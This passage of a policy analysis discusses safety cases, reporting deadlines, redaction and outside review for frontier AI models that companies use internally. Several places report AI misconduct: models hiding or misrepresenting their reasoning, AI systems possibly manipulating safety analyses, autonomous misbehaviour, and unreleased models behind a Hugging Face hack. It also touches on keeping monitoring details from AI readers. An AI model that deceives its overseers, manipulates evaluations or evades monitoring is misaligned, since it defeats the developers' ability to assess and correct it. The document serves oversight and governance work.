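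This argument gets harder to make as the model gets stronger, because a model far ahead of the public ones probably has the means to do harm. The company then has to rely on its controls and on evidence about the model's motives. Mills's sources cast doubt on both. They describe advanced models that are hard to contain and that sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it. For models that can automate research, Anthropic's policy recommends very high standards of evidence, because AI systems may have done much of the analysis and could have manipulated it.

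Restricting use reduces the risk while the company gathers evidence. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports Amodei's statement that Anthropic had delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, limiting its use while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. Anthropic will also experiment with waiting two weeks before it uses frontier models to train later ones. It delayed the public release by six weeks, and Amodei said the delay could last longer if safety and security had not improved enough by January.

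A restriction changes the deployment, so the restricted deployment needs its own safety case. Suppose 3,000 employees have access to a model, the chance that at least one of them attempts an attack in a given year is 1 in 1,000, and the model raises an attack's chance of success by 20 percentage points. The model then adds 0.02 percentage points to the yearly risk of a successful attack. If only 60 people keep their access, and they are no more likely than their colleagues to attempt an attack, the model adds 0.0004 percentage points.

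That assumption is optimistic, because a foreign intelligence service would try to recruit exactly those 60 people. Cutting the number of users also does little to prevent autonomous misbehaviour if the remaining 60 run thousands of agents. For that threat, the company would do better to remove permissions, for example by letting the model propose changes to training code but not make them.

Stopping is the right choice when the company can't make a convincing absolute case even for restricted use. The company should write down in advance which findings would lead it to stop, since once it has built its research around a model, it will find reasons to continue. Stopping still leaves some risk, because someone could steal the weights. Testing can also be risky. Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and other serious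 incidents. A company may therefore need a safety case before it can run the tests that the main safety case requires.

Some people at the companies and in the wider research community have discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use only. This would prevent outsiders from misusing the models through a public service, but the gap between internal and public models would probably keep growing. A company that did this could not expect public models to catch up and make its marginal risk small, so it would need to show that the model's total risk was acceptable for as long as it used the model.

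### When to report

Delaney and colleagues use three questions to determine what a developer should send to its regulator, and when:

1. **Is the system in scope?** It is if it poses a higher risk than any system the developer has released publicly. It might be more capable, have fewer safeguards, or come from a new kind of training that makes misalignment harder to rule out.
2. **Has something invalidated the previous safety case?** The answer is yes if the developer has no safety case, if the risk from means, motive or opportunity has increased, or if a significant and unforeseen incident has occurred. The developer then has 14 days to send an update. The update should be comprehensive if the old case has largely failed, and can cover only the changed factors if part of it still holds.
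3. **Have three months passed since the last report?** If so, the developer sends a quarterly report, which can largely repeat the previous one if little has changed.

If a company uses several similar models, it can report on the riskiest and explain why the argument extends to the others.

The scope question compares the system with the developer's own releases, whereas the guide's safety standard compares it with all public systems. If a company's best release scores 40 on a dangerous task and the best public model from any developer scores 60, the baseline is 40 for the scope question and 60 for the safety standard.

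| Internal model's score | In scope? | Roughly within the marginal standard? |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | No | Yes, but the company need not argue it |
| 50 | Yes | Yes |
| 70 | Yes | No |

On a single scale like this, the mismatch does no harm. The company's own releases are public too, so any model that outscores every public system is also in scope. The drawback is that a company behind its competitors has to report on a model that adds little risk.

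The mismatch matters more when the public tools change. If the competitor withdraws its model and the next best scores 45, the internal model that scored 50 may no longer meet the standard, although nothing has changed inside the company. None of the guide's three questions is directly about comparators. If a company relies on a comparator that is then withdrawn, it should treat the withdrawal as an increase in what an insider could gain from the internal model and update the safety case within the same 14 days.

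Anthropic's policy has slower deadlines and produces public documents, whereas the guide's reports go to regulators, with a redacted summary for the public.

| Event | Delaney and colleagues | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly riskier internal model | Comprehensive update within 14 days | Analysis within 30 days of determining this, for misalignment and automated research |
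| One part of the safety case weakens | Targeted update within 14 days | Next Risk Report, if the model is in scope |
| A significant, unforeseen incident | New safety case within 14 days | No separate deadline |
| No major change | Quarterly report | Risk Report every three to six months |

Anthropic's 30-day period begins only when it determines that the model is significantly riskier, so a slow assessment delays the deadline. Its Risk Reports partly make up for this. In each one, Anthropic must review any decision since the last report to deploy an in-scope model internally, explain how it made the decision, and assess whether the decision still looks reasonable. But a report can describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication, so this review could come up to seven months after the decision.

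Neither set of deadlines requires a report before staff start using the model. Anthropic began using Mythos Preview on 24 February. Counting from that day, a 14-day deadline would have fallen on 10 March, four weeks before the public announcement, and a 30-day deadline on 26 March. A company should finish its safety case before it gives staff the model, and use the time until the deadline only to prepare the case for other readers.

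### A row for each comparison

A report can present each comparison as one row of a table. The figures here are invented.

| Task and limit | Internal result | Comparator and date | Safeguards | Uncertainty | Strongest counterargument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break into a simulated company network; at most 10 points more success | 33%: 99 of 300 people with the internal model and public tools | 30%: 90 of 300 people with public tools, including open-weight model P; 9–13 November 2026 | Internal model: helpful-only. Model P: refusal training removed | +3 points; 95% interval from −4.4 to +10.4 | Participants had two days, but an insider could spend months, and the gap may grow with time |

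The company had decided in advance that the whole 95% interval must lie below 10 points, and it doesn't, so the company can't claim that the model adds no meaningful risk. The same result would pass with a 90% interval, which ends at 9.2 points. Because a company could be tempted to switch intervals after seeing the result, the report should say when it chose the margin and the confidence level. The company can now test more people or restrict access to the model.

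Delaney and colleagues ask for the strongest counterargument because it shows what evidence is missing. An entry that said only "more research is needed" would be useless here, but the company can act on the entry about time, for instance by giving a few participants a month and checking whether the gap widens.

They also want companies to explain any evidence they leave out, since readers can't otherwise tell a deliberate omission from an oversight. When METR assessed GPT-5, for example, it said that the model's limited ability to act as an agent made some sabotage tests unnecessary. If a company reuses an earlier study, the row should keep the study's original date.

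For autonomous misbehaviour, the comparison would usually be with the previous model in the same job. The row would then also need to list how many actions each model takes and what permissions it has.

### Redaction and outside review

Delaney and colleagues would let companies redact public summaries to protect intellectual property or public safety. They also warn that a misbehaving AI system might read the report, so a company should hesitate before publishing exactly how its monitoring works.

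Material on insider threats would go to regulators in a separate confidential annex, because details of access rules, staff vetting and monitoring could help a malicious employee. Keeping those details confidential is sensible, but the annex would also contain the uplift studies and the benchmark comparisons with public models, which best support a marginal argument. The public would then see mainly the case about autonomous misbehaviour, where comparison with public tools is weakest. A company could publish the size of the difference, its uncertainty and the name of the comparator, and keep the rest in the annex. Anthropic has already published results of this kind for Mythos Preview.

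Anthropic's policy allows redactions for legal reasons or to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy. Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists and tries to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees receive the full report, and all staff with regular clearance receive a version with minimal redactions. These readers know the company well enough to spot a misleading claim, and the policy lets them report possible violations anonymously, but they would be criticising their own employer.

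Anthropic must choose experienced outside reviewers who have no financial interest in the company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. Anthropic sends the reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the Board and the Trust, and asks them for public comments within 30 days. The review therefore normally arrives after Anthropic's executives have approved the report, although the company says it will work towards having reviews finished before the Board and the Trust consider it.

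METR's review of the August report did not appear until 5 November, 16 weeks after the 15 July date of the models it assessed. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in the review, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material. GovAI considers Risk Reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

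Closer access could make reviews faster. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic has brought METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture into the company and given them access to its models similar to what employees have. Reviewers who can test a model in its first days of internal use could comment while the company can still change its decision.

Half of the comparison in a marginal-risk case uses public tools, so a reviewer can repeat that half without access to the internal model if the company shares its tasks and scoring rules. This would show whether the company had underrated or overrated the public model.

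### When a comparison goes out of date

After a stronger model is released publicly, an old comparison overstates the risk that the internal model adds. The company can safely leave its controls as they are, and needs a new comparison only if it wants to rely on the lower figure. Any change to the internal model, its tools or the people who can use it may make the old comparison understate the added risk. For systems that keep changing, Lee and colleagues recommend indicators with alert limits that the developer sets in advance. For example, a company could track how many people have helpful-only access and reopen the safety case if the number passes 50.

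Incidents can invalidate a safety case without changing any test score. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) links the higher risk rating in Anthropic's August report to cybersecurity incidents involving the company's models. Any newer model that had been judged acceptable by comparison with those models then needed to be reassessed.

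Catching an employee trying to misuse a model would change the margin. In the earlier calculation, a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attempt gave a margin of 5 points. If the company raised its estimate to 1 in 100 after the incident, the margin would fall to half a point, and a model that had passed could fail with the same results.

The law may require the company to report the incident before it revises its safety case. According to Delaney and colleagues, developers covered by California's SB 53 have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone could soon be killed or seriously hurt. The EU Code of Practice allows between two and 15 days, depending on severity. The guide allows 14 days for a new safety case but sets no rule for what the model may do in the meantime. The cautious course is to withdraw the permissions involved in the incident immediately and restore them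 only when the new case supports them.
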